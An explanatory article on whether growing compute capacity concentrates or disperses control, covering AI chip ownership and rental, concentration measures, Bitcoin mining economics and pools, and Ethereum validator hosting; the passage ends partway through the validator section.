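# Whether growing hardware capacity concentrates or disperses power over compute

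## What control over compute means and how it is measured

Compute is the capacity to perform calculations. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the word refers mainly to the specialised chips that companies use to build and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's stock of these chips roughly tripled during 2025. Some observers expect this growth to spread control over computation by putting more hardware in more hands, while others expect it to favour the few firms that make the chips, own the data centres or set a network's rules.

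Much of the vocabulary for measuring control over compute comes from research on Bitcoin, the digital currency that started in 2009 and set off an earlier version of this dispute. Its supporters promised a payment system that nobody would control, and researchers have spent more than a decade checking whether that promise held.

### Chips, data centres and networks

An AI chip is a processor suited to the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Chips vary widely in speed, so analysts often measure a mix of them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak calculation speed. Peak speed comes from the specification sheet, and chips usually run slower in practice.

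Most AI chips sit in data centres, buildings that supply thousands of machines with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. A company that wants compute can build its own data centre or rent time on a cloud company's chips.

Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers over an enormous body of data. Running the model to answer a request, called inference, takes much less computation each time, but the requests add up. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half its compute for research and training and the other half to serve roughly a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Training a leading model takes a great many chips working together for weeks or months, while a small finished model runs on a laptop. So a party may be able to run capable AI that it has no prospect of training.

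A decentralised network is a system that many separately owned computers run together using a shared protocol. The best-studied examples are blockchains, which are shared records of transactions that no single company needs to keep. On Bitcoin, miners compete to add each new block of transactions by performing huge numbers of calculations. Many join a mining pool, a service that combines their work and usually decides which transactions go into the blocks. On Ethereum and similar networks, validators confirm entries and lock up tokens as a deposit, called a stake. Anyone may join these networks. Their security assumes that no hostile coalition holds too much of the mining power or the stake. The threshold is one half of the mining power on Bitcoin and, for some kinds of disruption, one third of the stake on Ethereum.

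### Four kinds of control

Controlling compute can mean making the hardware, owning it, using it, or setting the rules for its use. At Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, different parties have these roles. Nvidia designed the chips. SpaceX owns them because it absorbed xAI, the AI company that built the site. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses them. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole facility, which has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The rules come partly from the rental contract and partly from American law, which binds all three companies.

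Among the largest AI companies, the company that uses the compute is often not the one that owns it. OpenAI may have used more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025, yet Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Google owns an enormous fleet of chips, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only a portion because Google rents much of the fleet to outside customers and needs more for its other products. A company that rents chips decides what they compute during the contract, while the owner decides whether to rent them out again afterward and at what price. Their relative power depends on the length of the contract and on how easily each could replace the other, neither of which can be measured by counting chips.

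Rules constrain even parties with access to plenty of hardware. A cloud company's terms of service can define what research a customer may do, how long the company keeps data and when it may suspend an account. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this private governance. The decisions are legally private, but customers who depend on the service and cannot easily leave are bound by them much as they are by law.

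A government can claim authority over a data centre because it stands on the country's territory or because a company from that country operates it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of their investment value, and 56 percent of the value among projects with reported AI uses. These figures are rough because they rely on public announcements and use investment as a proxy for computing capacity, and because no operator could be identified for 36 percent of the value. A legal claim also has little effect unless a government can enforce it. Still, a country that builds data centres at home to escape foreign control has good reason to ask who will run them. Nvidia and the large cloud firms now sell "AI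 sovereignty" products to such governments, but *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, concludes that these products often change the form of the dependence they are meant to end.

Control of a blockchain is similarly divided. *SoK* (Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias, 2022), a survey whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", separates the manufacturers of the machines from the cloud providers that host them, the operators who hold the mining power or stake, and the people who settle disputes about the protocol. A validator may own its stake outright but keep it on a rented cloud server and run software that a small group of developers wrote. The survey proposes a strict test, which a blockchain fails if a single legal person controls enough of any one layer to break a property that users rely on, such as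 the network's ability to keep processing transactions. A network with ten thousand independent operators would fail if one company hosted most of their machines and could halt the network by switching them off.

### Two arguments about growth

The first argument for dispersal is that prices are falling. Epoch AI calculates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year, so a fixed budget buys twice as much every 1.7 years. The cost of running models is falling even faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten per year. At that pace, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost between $10 and $40 in two years. Work that only a leading laboratory could afford becomes affordable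 for universities, then small firms, then hobbyists.

Nvidia's large profit margin also encourages other companies to design chips. Google and Amazon have done so for their own data centres, and Google has recently begun selling its chips, called TPUs, to outside customers with its partner Broadcom. New cloud companies such as CoreWeave, often called neoclouds, rent out AI chips, which gives developers more suppliers to choose from. The leading AI models also face competition from less capable ones. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, predicted concentration at the frontier but intense competition behind it. Anyone with enough hardware can run open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters, without asking the developer.

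Phones, laptops and gaming computers that people already own sit idle for much of the day, and a shared protocol can in principle pool them without a central owner. Bitcoin began this way, on ordinary processors. If pooling works for AI, each new device adds to a reserve of compute that no data-centre company can withdraw. Supporters of dispersal need only enough pooled compute for the work they want to do, even if the largest companies have more.

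The case for concentration starts with the cost structure. Training an advanced model costs a lot up front, while serving each additional user costs little. Suppose training costs $1 billion. A firm with ten million users must recover $100 from each, while a firm with a billion users needs only $1. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes this as a standard economy of scale, in which average cost falls as output rises, giving the larger firm an advantage. Vipra and Korinek go further and see a tendency towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

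Chip shortages increase large buyers' advantage. As Marciniak points out, a firm with enough money can reserve scarce capacity years ahead. Late or small buyers get what remains. The biggest buyers may also pay less. Google and Amazon get the chips they design at roughly the cost of production plus a manufacturer's margin, which Epoch AI says is typically lower than Nvidia's. Two of the most important rivals to Nvidia's chips therefore strengthen two of the largest data-centre owners.

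Compute makes better models possible, better models bring in customers, and the customers' money pays for the next round of hardware. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, three times its 2025 spending. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which two developers together use 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the world total. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. Everyone else's compute can still grow quickly during this period, even as their share falls to roughly 20 percent.

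The case is deliberately naive, and chip production might not keep up with the leaders' demand, according to the same analysis. Scarcity also comes and goes. The rental price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30 percent in the early months of 2026, but by late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. A glut helps renters and newcomers while it lasts, but it doesn't remove the fixed costs of training.

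Much of the disagreement is over whether to measure control by the amount of compute someone has or by their share of the total. Cheaper chips give everybody more computation per dollar, and the argument for dispersal relies on this gain. But if everybody's dollar buys 49 percent more, shares change only when some increase their spending faster than others. A university that can now run last year's best model has gained a useful capability, even if its share of the world's compute has halved. Whether that counts as more control depends on whether the university wants to analyse its own data, for which the absolute amount matters, or to keep up with the firms at the frontier, for which its share matters.

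### Measures of concentration

Four measures of concentration recur in research on markets and blockchains. Each starts from a list of holders and their shares.

- The **top-k share** is the combined share of the k largest holders. The statement that five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, an Epoch AI estimate for the end of 2025, is a top-5 share of ownership.
- The **Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI)** is the sum of the squared shares: HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ². Squaring gives large holders extra weight. The index runs from near 0, for many equal holders, to 1 for a single holder. Competition authorities usually write it on a scale up to 10,000.
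- The **Gini coefficient** measures inequality. It is the average difference between all pairs of holders, divided by twice the average holding. Equal holdings give 0, and extreme inequality among many holders gives a value close to 1.
- The **Nakamoto coefficient** is the smallest number of holders whose combined share passes the threshold for control of a network, often one half.

If five holders have shares of 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 percent, the HHI is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.26, about what four equal holders would give. The largest holder has less than half, but it and either 20 percent holder together have 60 percent, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 2.

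If one hundred newcomers then arrive with 0.1 percent each, they hold 10 percent together, and the shares of the original five shrink proportionally, to 36, 18, 18, 9 and 9 percent. The last column of the table shows the case where all the newcomers join a pool run by the largest holder, so that this holder directs 46 percent.

| Measure | Five holders | 100 independent newcomers | Same newcomers in the largest holder's pool |
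|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Top-3 share | 80% | 72% | 82% |
| HHI | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The number of participants has grown twenty-one-fold, but two of them can still outvote everyone else, so counting participants does not measure control. It would take 167 independent newcomers of this size to push the top two below half. If the hundred newcomers join the big pool instead, the system becomes more concentrated than it was at the start.

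The measures also conflict. When the independent newcomers arrive, the HHI falls because the large shares have shrunk, while the Gini coefficient triples because most holders are now tiny. Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*, object to using the Gini coefficient for decentralisation because a system with a single holder scores 0, which counts as perfect equality. They prefer Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict who will produce the next block. Yet the newcomers raise entropy from 2.1 to 3.0 bits, the equivalent of going from about four equal holders to about eight, even though the same two holders still command a majority. The Nakamoto coefficient is a better guide to who could seize a blockchain, and Ju and colleagues recommend it for that purpose.

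Its weakness is that it needs a threshold. Bitcoin has one, because a miner with more than half of the network's computing power can rewrite recent transactions. Nothing comparable happens when an AI company passes half of the world's chips, and a company with a tenth of them may be able to train any model it likes. The top-k share and the HHI describe the distribution of AI hardware well enough, but neither has a built-in line at which control begins. *Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains* (2024) shows that a holder with more than half must push the HHI above 0.25, because 0.5 squared is already 0.25. An HHI of 0.25 or less therefore rules out a majority holder, but a higher one does not prove that a majority holder exists, since the five holders above score 0.26 without one.

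Evidence from real networks partly agrees with the arithmetic. Ju and colleagues compared the number of participants with entropy and found a near-perfect correlation on blockchains where a central authority admits the validators, but a weaker one on open networks such as Bitcoin and Ethereum. *SoK*, a later survey from the Edinburgh group (Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues, 2025), tested a range of measures on five blockchains. It found that participation was separate from decentralisation on networks that rely on mining, but that the two moved together on networks that rely on stake. More participants may therefore accompany more widely shared control in some systems, but an analyst has to check whether they do in the system being studied.

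As the variation with the pool suggests, analysts must decide whom to count as one holder before they apply any formula. A mining pool can be counted as one entity or as thousands of miners. Most of the studies in the 2025 survey did not try to group accounts or machines by owner, and Ovezik and colleagues think this probably made the networks look more decentralised than they were. The same choice arises with AI hardware. A chip that Microsoft owns and OpenAI rents counts towards Microsoft's share in a table of owners and OpenAI's share in a table of users. Both tables can be right, and their HHIs may differ widely.

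Control over compute matters because whoever can train and run advanced AI has a large say in what it is used for. The organisations that control the compute also set the agenda for what gets built and tested, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), while academic researchers and smaller firms work with orders of magnitude less. Marciniak warns that researchers without large-scale hardware may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its own systems. Control also matters more as AI becomes able to do more kinds of work, and Vipra and Korinek thought in 2023 that the market for advanced AI models might eventually extend to the whole economy. People who agree that control over compute matters still disagree about whether it would be safer with a few holders or many.

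## Bitcoin mining and the move to specialised chips

Bitcoin has the longest record of growing computing capacity on a network that anyone may join. In October 2020 its miners made about 144 exahashes, or 144 billion billion guesses, per second, according to Arnosti and Weinberg's *Bitcoin* (2022). By 2026 the rate was above 1,000 exahashes per second, as NewsBTC reported in *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026).

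Each guess is an attempt to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the miner who solves it adds the next block of transactions. Nobody knows a method that beats guessing at random, so a miner with 5 percent of the network's computing power, or hash rate, finds about 5 percent of the blocks. The winner receives any transaction fees plus a fixed number of new bitcoins, which was set at 3.125 per block in 2026 and halves roughly every four years. The protocol also resets the puzzle's difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, to keep the average wait at ten minutes however many machines are running. The puzzle gets easier when machines switch off. On 14 November 2026 the difficulty fell by 9.13 percent, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026). Apart from the brief lag before each reset, new machines only change how miners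 divide the same payment.

### From home computers to ASICs

Bitcoin's founder, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, expected people to mine on ordinary computers and described the system as "essentially one-CPU-one-vote". Miners soon found that they could guess faster with graphics chips. Some then bought chips that users can rewire for a single task, and from 2013 miners turned to application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) built only for mining. An ASIC uses about a thousandth as much energy per guess as a graphics chip, according to Arnosti and Weinberg. *Corporate Capture of Blockchain Governance* (Ferreira, Li and Nikolowa, 2020) cites an estimate that ASICs did practically all Bitcoin mining by 2015.

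Because the payment is fixed, every new generation of machines cut the earnings of the old one. *Bitcoin Mining Decentralization via Cost Analysis* (2016) describes how specialised hardware reduced the owners of graphics chips to a small fraction of the network, and concludes that the number of miners had already peaked. The newest machines use about a third as much energy per guess as a leading 2020 model, according to *The State of Bitcoin Mining, H1 2026* (2026), published by D-Central, which sells and repairs mining equipment. Someone with an old machine has to replace it, find cheaper electricity or stop mining.

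Home computers are far more numerous than they were in 2009, and any of them could join the network, but their owners would spend more on electricity than they could expect to earn. Independent miners, who work outside the big commercial operations, had found 41 blocks in 2026 by 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026). The whole network produces roughly 48,000 blocks in that time.

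### A contest over a fixed reward

The move to ASICs explains why hobbyists left, but not why the professional miners who replaced them should be few. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in an earlier version of *Bitcoin*, offer an explanation that needs only small differences in cost between miners. In their model, miner i chooses an amount of computing power qᵢ and pays cᵢ per unit. The total reward is 1, and miner i receives the share xᵢ = qᵢ/Σq, where Σq is the computing power of all miners combined. Each miner chooses the amount that maximises its profit, xᵢ − cᵢqᵢ, given the others' choices.

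A new machine earns part of the reward, but it also dilutes what its owner's existing machines earn. A miner with 40 percent of the network takes 40 percent of a new machine's earnings from itself. One more unit of power is therefore worth (1 − xᵢ)/Σq to miner i, who stops buying when this value has fallen to cᵢ. If c* stands for 1/Σq, the reward per unit of power, then rearranging gives the equilibrium share:

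xᵢ = max(1 − cᵢ/c*, 0)

A miner whose cost is c* or more does not mine. c* is the value at which the miners' shares add up to 1, and it equals the sum of the active miners' costs divided by one less than the number of active miners.

Miners with equal costs get equal shares, so a thousand can coexist. Cost differences quickly change this. Any active miner i must have a cost below c*, so another miner j's share is at least 1 − cⱼ/cᵢ. A miner whose costs are 20 percent below an active rival's must therefore hold at least 20 percent of the network's computing power. The same bound can keep newcomers out. Suppose a newcomer faces three miners with costs 20 percent below its own and five with costs 10 percent below. If it were active, those eight would need at least 3 × 20 + 5 × 10 = 110 percent of the network, which is impossible, so it stays out.

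If three miners have costs of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, then c* = 2.7/2 = 1.35, and their shares are about 41, 33 and 26 percent. Ten newcomers with costs of 1.4 are above c* and can't cover their expenses, so they stay out and the shares don't change. If the newcomers' costs are 1.2, all ten enter, c* falls to 14.7/12 = 1.225, and each newcomer gets about 2 percent. The number of miners rises from three to thirteen and total computing power grows by a tenth, but the two miners with the lowest costs still hold 61 percent.

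Better hardware doesn't necessarily help the newcomers. If new chips halve everybody's costs, total computing power doubles and each miner's share stays the same. If instead machines become 0.3 per unit cheaper for everyone while electricity costs stay the same, the original three miners' costs fall to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the newcomers' costs fall from 1.2 to 0.9. But c* also falls to 0.9, so all ten newcomers drop out. Cheaper machines make electricity a larger part of total cost, and the newcomers were at a disadvantage on electricity.

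Economies of scale concentrate mining further. Large miners may pay less per unit for power, cooling and equipment, and some can gain more than their proportional share of rewards through strategic behaviour. Arnosti and Weinberg represent these advantages by making rewards proportional to qᵢ^α, with α above 1. Because no miner will take part at a loss, they show that each participant must have a share of at least 1 − 1/α. At most α/(α − 1) miners can then survive, even if they all have the same cost. The limit is 11 miners when α = 1.1 and 21 when α = 1.05. An inefficient miner that is already large may also keep out a more efficient newcomer, which cannot happen in the version without economies of scale.

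The 2022 version of the model applies the share formula to real prices. On 13 October 2020 the reward came to about $0.93 per exahash. The model predicts that a miner with costs of $0.88 per exahash would hold 5.4 percent of the network in equilibrium, and that one with costs of $0.83 would hold 10.8 percent and make four times the profit. These shares and profits were not observed among actual miners.

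### Capacity limits and upgrades

In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, the lowest-cost miner can buy unlimited power at a constant unit cost. In practice, large miners sign wholesale contracts that cap their electricity supply. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah, 2021) represents this limit by adding a term (γ/2)qᵢ² to each miner's costs, so that each further unit costs more than the last. A larger γ means a tighter limit. The lowest-cost miners therefore stop growing earlier, which leaves room for others.

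In the worked example, γ = 1 raises the cost of the leader's next unit from 0.8 to about 1.0, which is enough for the ten newcomers with costs of 1.4 to start mining. If the value of the reward then doubles, perhaps because the price of bitcoin has risen, the newcomers expand faster than the leaders, and the combined share of the top two falls below half.

| Miners in the example | Active miners | Largest share | Top-two share | Each newcomer |
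|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three originals only | 3 | 41% | 74% | |
| Plus ten with costs of 1.4 | 3 | 41% | 74% | 0% |
| Plus ten with costs of 1.2 | 13 | 35% | 61% | 2.0% |
| Plus ten with costs of 1.4, capacity limits | 13 | 30% | 56% | 2.3% |
| Same, reward doubled | 13 | 25% | 46% | 3.6% |

Without capacity limits, doubling the reward would double every active miner's computing power and leave their shares of the total unchanged. When capacity is limited, mining becomes more dispersed as the reward grows and more concentrated as it shrinks. Capponi and colleagues point to reports that many small Chinese mining farms closed after the reward halved in 2020.

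The model also lets miners replace old machines before competing. Every active miner closes the same fraction of the gap between its own costs and those of the newest hardware. Miners with the oldest machines have the widest gap, so they gain the most and take share from the leaders. This effect also depends on the capacity limits. As γ approaches zero, the advantage small miners get from upgrading shrinks to a minimum.

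The disagreement is about whether growth helps or hurts a mining company. Size is an advantage if α is above 1 and a handicap if γ is above 0. Both can be true of the same company at different times. A site's grid connection may be full this year, but over several years its owner can build elsewhere, which is easier for a company with cheap capital. Small miners also have to obtain the new machines. Capponi and colleagues account for this by giving less efficient miners higher upgrade costs, and they cite Cambridge surveys in which small miners complained of trouble raising money and getting the latest equipment on time. If those obstacles are large enough, hardware progress mainly helps the companies that can buy first.

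To test for capacity limits, Capponi and colleagues compared quarterly changes in Bitcoin's total hash rate with changes in the mining reward one quarter earlier. A 1 percent rise in the reward was associated with a rise of only about 0.3 percent in hash rate. If capacity were unlimited, the expected rise would be 1 percent. But slow deliveries could produce the same pattern, and the paper describes severe shortages of machines. The network total also doesn't show whether large or small miners added the capacity. The paper's simulations of Bitcoin also show dispersal, but they assume twenty miners with evenly spaced costs because nobody can observe miners' actual costs.

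### Bitmain and the market for machines

Few firms make the ASICs that mining companies need. *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* (2014) counted about a dozen manufacturers, which controlled the whole market. The paper warned that they could conceal how many machines they had sold. Buyers need this number to judge whether mining will be profitable, because each machine that someone else runs reduces what their own machines earn.

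Arnosti and Weinberg added a hardware market to their 2022 model and found that the manufacturer with the lowest production costs sells machines to its competitors in most cases, even if it also mines. In the model, miners first set prices for the machines they make, then decide how much computing power to acquire from the cheapest source. If one producer can make machines at a lower cost than anyone else, it supplies every machine in any equilibrium with sales. It can charge no more than the next-best maker's production cost, because that rival would otherwise undercut it. There would be no sales only if every miner with low operating costs could also make its own machines cheaply enough to mine at a profit, which Arnosti and Weinberg consider unlikely.

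Bitmain, a Chinese company, put its share of the market for mining machines at about 75 percent in its 2018 prospectus. It also mined on its own account, earning 9.6 percent of worldwide mining revenue in 2016 and 6.2 percent in 2017. In late 2019 CoinShares, an investment firm, estimated that Bitmain's share by hash rate had slipped from about 70 to about 66 percent within months, as The Block reported in *Chinese bitcoin miners control 65% of the crypto network's processing power*. A later estimate from CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, gives Bitmain 82 percent, its Chinese rival MicroBT 15 percent and Canaan 2.1 percent. These estimates use different methods, so they don't show a steady trend, but Bitmain has stayed far ahead through years of rapid growth. The hardware market is highly oligopolistic, according to a summary of a recent industry survey from the University of Cambridge.

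In 2017, researchers discovered a backdoor through which Bitmain could have shut down any of its Antminer models. For a time, a single manufacturer could therefore have shut down most of the Bitcoin network, whoever owned the machines. Manufacturers usually lose this kind of control when they sell their hardware.

Ferreira and colleagues describe how commercial incentives can give a maker of mining machines influence over Bitcoin's rules. Most miners pay a fee to a mining pool, and lower fees leave them with more money for machines. The leading manufacturer therefore has a reason to open its own pool and push fees down, even if the pool itself earns little. When participants disagree about a change to the protocol, they can in effect vote by directing their computing power to rival versions of the blockchain, and pool operators typically decide where their members' power goes. A manufacturer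 that opened a pool only to sell more machines can therefore gain a large say over the rules.

In January 2020 Bitmain's two wholly owned pools, AntPool and BTC.com, together had 22.6 percent of Bitcoin's hash rate. The company had also invested in another large pool, ViaBTC, which helped create a rival currency, Bitcoin Cash, in 2017 after a dispute over block size. In 2020 Bitmain and its partners proposed that Bitcoin Cash miners give up 12.5 percent of their block rewards to pay for development. They threatened to reject the blocks of anyone who refused, and with 64.9 percent of that network's hash rate they could have carried out the threat.

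Mining power has not always settled such disputes. Every miner declared support for SegWit2x, a 2017 proposal to change Bitcoin itself, but its backers dropped it because other groups in the Bitcoin community objected. Users, exchanges and merchants can refuse to follow a version of the protocol that miners prefer. Ferreira and colleagues allow for this but regard it as a weak check, because a currency is worth less to people who leave its main network on their own.

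### Who runs the pools

Pools pay their members regularly, whereas a small miner working alone might wait decades to find a block. A pool's operator usually writes the block template, which lists the transactions to include, but the members own the machines. Statistics on pools therefore measure control over the content of blocks and are only weak evidence of who owns the hardware.

*Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c.me, 2025) tracked pools by the labels they leave in their blocks. Mining was less concentrated in May 2017 than at any other time since pools came to dominate it. The mid-2026 figures come from about a week of blocks recorded in Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*, so they partly reflect chance.

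| Period | Two largest pools | Six largest pools |
|---|---:|---:|
| May 2017 | under 30% | under 65% |
| 2019–2022 | about 35% | about 75% |
| December 2023 | over 55% | about 90% |
| Mid-2026 | 47% | 84% |

In the 2026 table, the American pool Foundry has 31.6 percent, AntPool 15.3, F2Pool 11.4, SpiderPool 10.7 and ViaBTC 9.1. It takes the three largest pools to pass half, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 3.

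The pool labels probably understate concentration. Several smaller pools have sent their members templates almost identical to AntPool's, which suggests, according to b10c.me, that they pass on AntPool's work under their own names. If a miner leaves AntPool for one of these pools, AntPool may still select the transactions. If these pools are counted as part of AntPool, AntPool and Foundry directed between 60 and 70 percent of the hash rate in 2023 and 2024, and six template producers made at least 96 percent of blocks. If the suspected pools were still passing on AntPool's templates in mid-2026, the AntPool group's share in the Hashrate Index table would be about 26 percent. The group and Foundry would together have 58 percent, and the Nakamoto coefficient would be 2. In November 2026 Binance planned to close its pool, one of the suspected group, and Brooks (2026), in *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens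 Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns*, expected its miners to move to larger operators.

Pool operators already use their discretion in small ways. *Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy* (2026) lists a report that AntPool and F2Pool left a newly introduced type of transaction out of their blocks in 2021. It also lists reports that AntPool and then the largest pool began accepting transactions with fees below the customary minimum in July 2025. A user whose transaction one pool ignores can wait for another pool to include it, but this works less well when few operators write the block templates. According to b10c.me, a pool with 40 percent of the hash rate has roughly an even chance of outpacing all the others over six blocks, which would let it replace recent entries in the record.

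Miners can leave a pool. In 2014, they withdrew their machines from GHash.io in protest when it came close to half of Bitcoin's hash rate. Capponi and colleagues consider a lasting takeover by a pool unlikely because miners can leave and would lose money if an attack damaged Bitcoin. Arnosti and Weinberg cite an argument that the size of pools doesn't matter if switching is easy. But miners have to notice a problem before they leave over it, and problems are harder to notice when pools relay someone else's templates under their own names.

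Newer software lets pool members write their own block templates. Ocean, a pool that offers this, found about 2 percent of blocks in the mid-2026 table. Wider use would move control over which transactions go into blocks from pools back to miners, without changing who owns the machines.

Pool concentration rose while mining hardware grew rapidly, but the growth may not have caused it. Foundry, a large American pool, mined its first blocks at the end of 2020 and reached 30 percent of the hash rate by January 2023. China banned mining during that period, and its observed share of the hash rate fell to almost nothing, while the American share more than doubled between April and August 2021 to 35.4 percent, as Fortune (2021) reported from Cambridge data. Foundry was well placed to benefit from this shift. The ban also showed that a government could remove the world's biggest mining industry from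 its territory within months, regardless of how many companies owned the machines.

### Who owns the machines

The mining contest models are about owners, and the data on ownership are much poorer. A Cambridge study estimated in 2017 that eleven large organisations controlled more than half of Bitcoin's mining power. For its more recent *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 49 firms that together ran 48 percent of Bitcoin's mining power. Those 49 are the firms that answered the survey, not necessarily the largest, so the two figures don't show that ownership has spread.

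Stock-market listings have made part of the industry easier to see. Analysts could trace only 16.7 percent of the hash rate to known owners in January 2022, and that share doubled in three years, according to TheEnergyMag (2025). By August 2025 listed companies were mining over 32 percent of new bitcoins, the same trade publication reported in *Over 32% of All Bitcoin Now Comes From Public Miners* (2025). Some of the increase reflects better disclosure by companies that were already mining, and the listed companies' share is split among many firms.

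MARA Pool, which found 5.9 percent of blocks in the mid-2026 table, gives a rough idea of how much of the network one owner may have. It is a private pool, so its share is closer to a single company's holdings than Foundry's is. Under Arnosti and Weinberg's basic formula, an owner with that share has costs only 5.9 percent below the break-even level. Electricity prices and machine efficiency vary by much more than that, and a miner with a 20 percent cost advantage over any active rival should have at least a fifth of the network. No such owner is visible. One could be using several pools, but the pattern fits Capponi and colleagues' capacity limits better than a contest in which the lowest-cost miner can expand indefinitely.

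The evidence on machine production supports Arnosti and Weinberg. A manufacturer can sell to any number of sites, so an electricity shortage at one doesn't cap its sales. Many companies can own mining machines while one company makes most of them and two or three pools decide what those machines put into blocks.

### Mining sites and AI

Since mining pays a fixed reward, a company with a large electricity supply has to consider whether another use of that electricity would earn more, and AI is now the main candidate. An ASIC built for Bitcoin can't run a language model, so a miner that switches must replace its chips. It keeps the site, the power connection and the right to use that connection, although AI hardware often needs better cooling and networking.

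In August 2025 TheEnergyMag described several mining companies moving in this direction. HIVE was supplying computing power from graphics chips to an AI cloud run by Bell Canada, while still ordering more Bitcoin machines from Bitmain. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, had a pending deal to acquire Core Scientific, another large miner, and it was unclear how much mining would continue afterwards.

This competition for sites could spread mining more evenly. A miner that keeps mining gives up the rent an AI company would pay for its site, and the best sites command the highest rents. If this lost rent raises the cost of the lowest-cost miner in the worked example from 0.8 to 0.9, its share falls from 41 to 36 percent. The difficulty adjustment also passes the earnings of departing miners to those that remain. The effect on the AI side depends on the contract. HIVE sells access to computing power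 and so remains a supplier, whereas a sale to CoreWeave would transfer a miner's power supply and buildings to a company that already rents out AI chips on a large scale.

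## Who runs and hosts Ethereum and Solana validators

Ethereum also relied on miners until September 2022, when it switched to proof of stake and cut its electricity use by about 99.95 percent, as Costa Hackspacher, Trautwein and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Ethereum Energy Consumption via Network Mapping*. Under proof of stake, a participant's chance of adding the next block depends on the size of its stake, not on how fast its computer can calculate. A validator needs a machine that can keep up with the network, but more or faster machines would not win it more blocks. Proof of stake therefore has no equivalent of the race to ASICs that drove hobbyists out of Bitcoin mining. If hardware were the main obstacle to taking part, control over Ethereum and Solana should be spread widely.

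### Validators, machines and operators

An Ethereum validator is an account, not a machine. Until 2025 each one counted for at most 32 ether (ETH), the network's currency, so someone who wanted to stake 3,200 ETH set up a hundred validators, which could all run on one computer. *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (Heimbach, Vonlanthen et al., 2024) puts the number of active validators at more than one million, but over three days the study's crawler found only 8,941 internet addresses that accepted connections from other Ethereum nodes. Other machines sit behind firewalls, so the true number of machines is higher, though still far below a million.

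An upgrade in 2025 raised the limit per validator to 2,048 ETH, which allows an operator to merge 64 validators at the old limit into one. The number of validators can therefore fall steeply without any operator leaving. Everstake, a company that runs validators for customers, lists this consolidation among the year's main changes in *Ethereum (ETH) Staking Insights & Protocol Analysis* (2026).

The number of independent operators depends on how staking pools are counted. These pools accept deposits of any size and use them to fund validators, which hired operators often run. The largest pool, Lido, held nearly a third of all staked ETH in 2024. In *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer*, Grandjean, Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2023) counted Lido's 30 operators as separate parties, but they called this the optimistic reading and also calculated a pessimistic one. The operators run the machines,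 so they could refuse an order from Lido. But many of them work for several pools, and Heimbach and colleagues found five cases in which two pools had validators on the same machine, so both would lose validators if it failed.

### Locating validators in 2024

Ethereum validators don't publish their internet addresses, but Heimbach and colleagues found a way to infer many of them. Each validator sends a signed vote about every six and a half minutes. To limit traffic, Ethereum divides the votes among 64 channels, and an ordinary node relays votes in only two. If a node keeps sending one validator's votes in channels other than those two, that validator is probably running on that node.

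For three days in May 2024, the researchers ran three listening nodes on Amazon's cloud, in Virginia, Frankfurt and Seoul, and a fourth on a server in Zurich. The nodes stayed connected to 4,372 machines, about half of those they could have reached, for long enough to check for validators, and detected them on 52 percent of those 4,372. After removing 17 addresses that seemed to be relaying messages for other people's validators, the researchers had located 161,057 validators, more than 15 percent of the total.

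About half of the machines with validators were in cloud data centres, and the rest used home internet connections. But the cloud machines ran around 90 percent of the validators, which left home stakers with about a tenth of the votes. More than half of the machines had four validators or fewer, while the machines of the largest staking pools had an average of 709, and one had 19,390.

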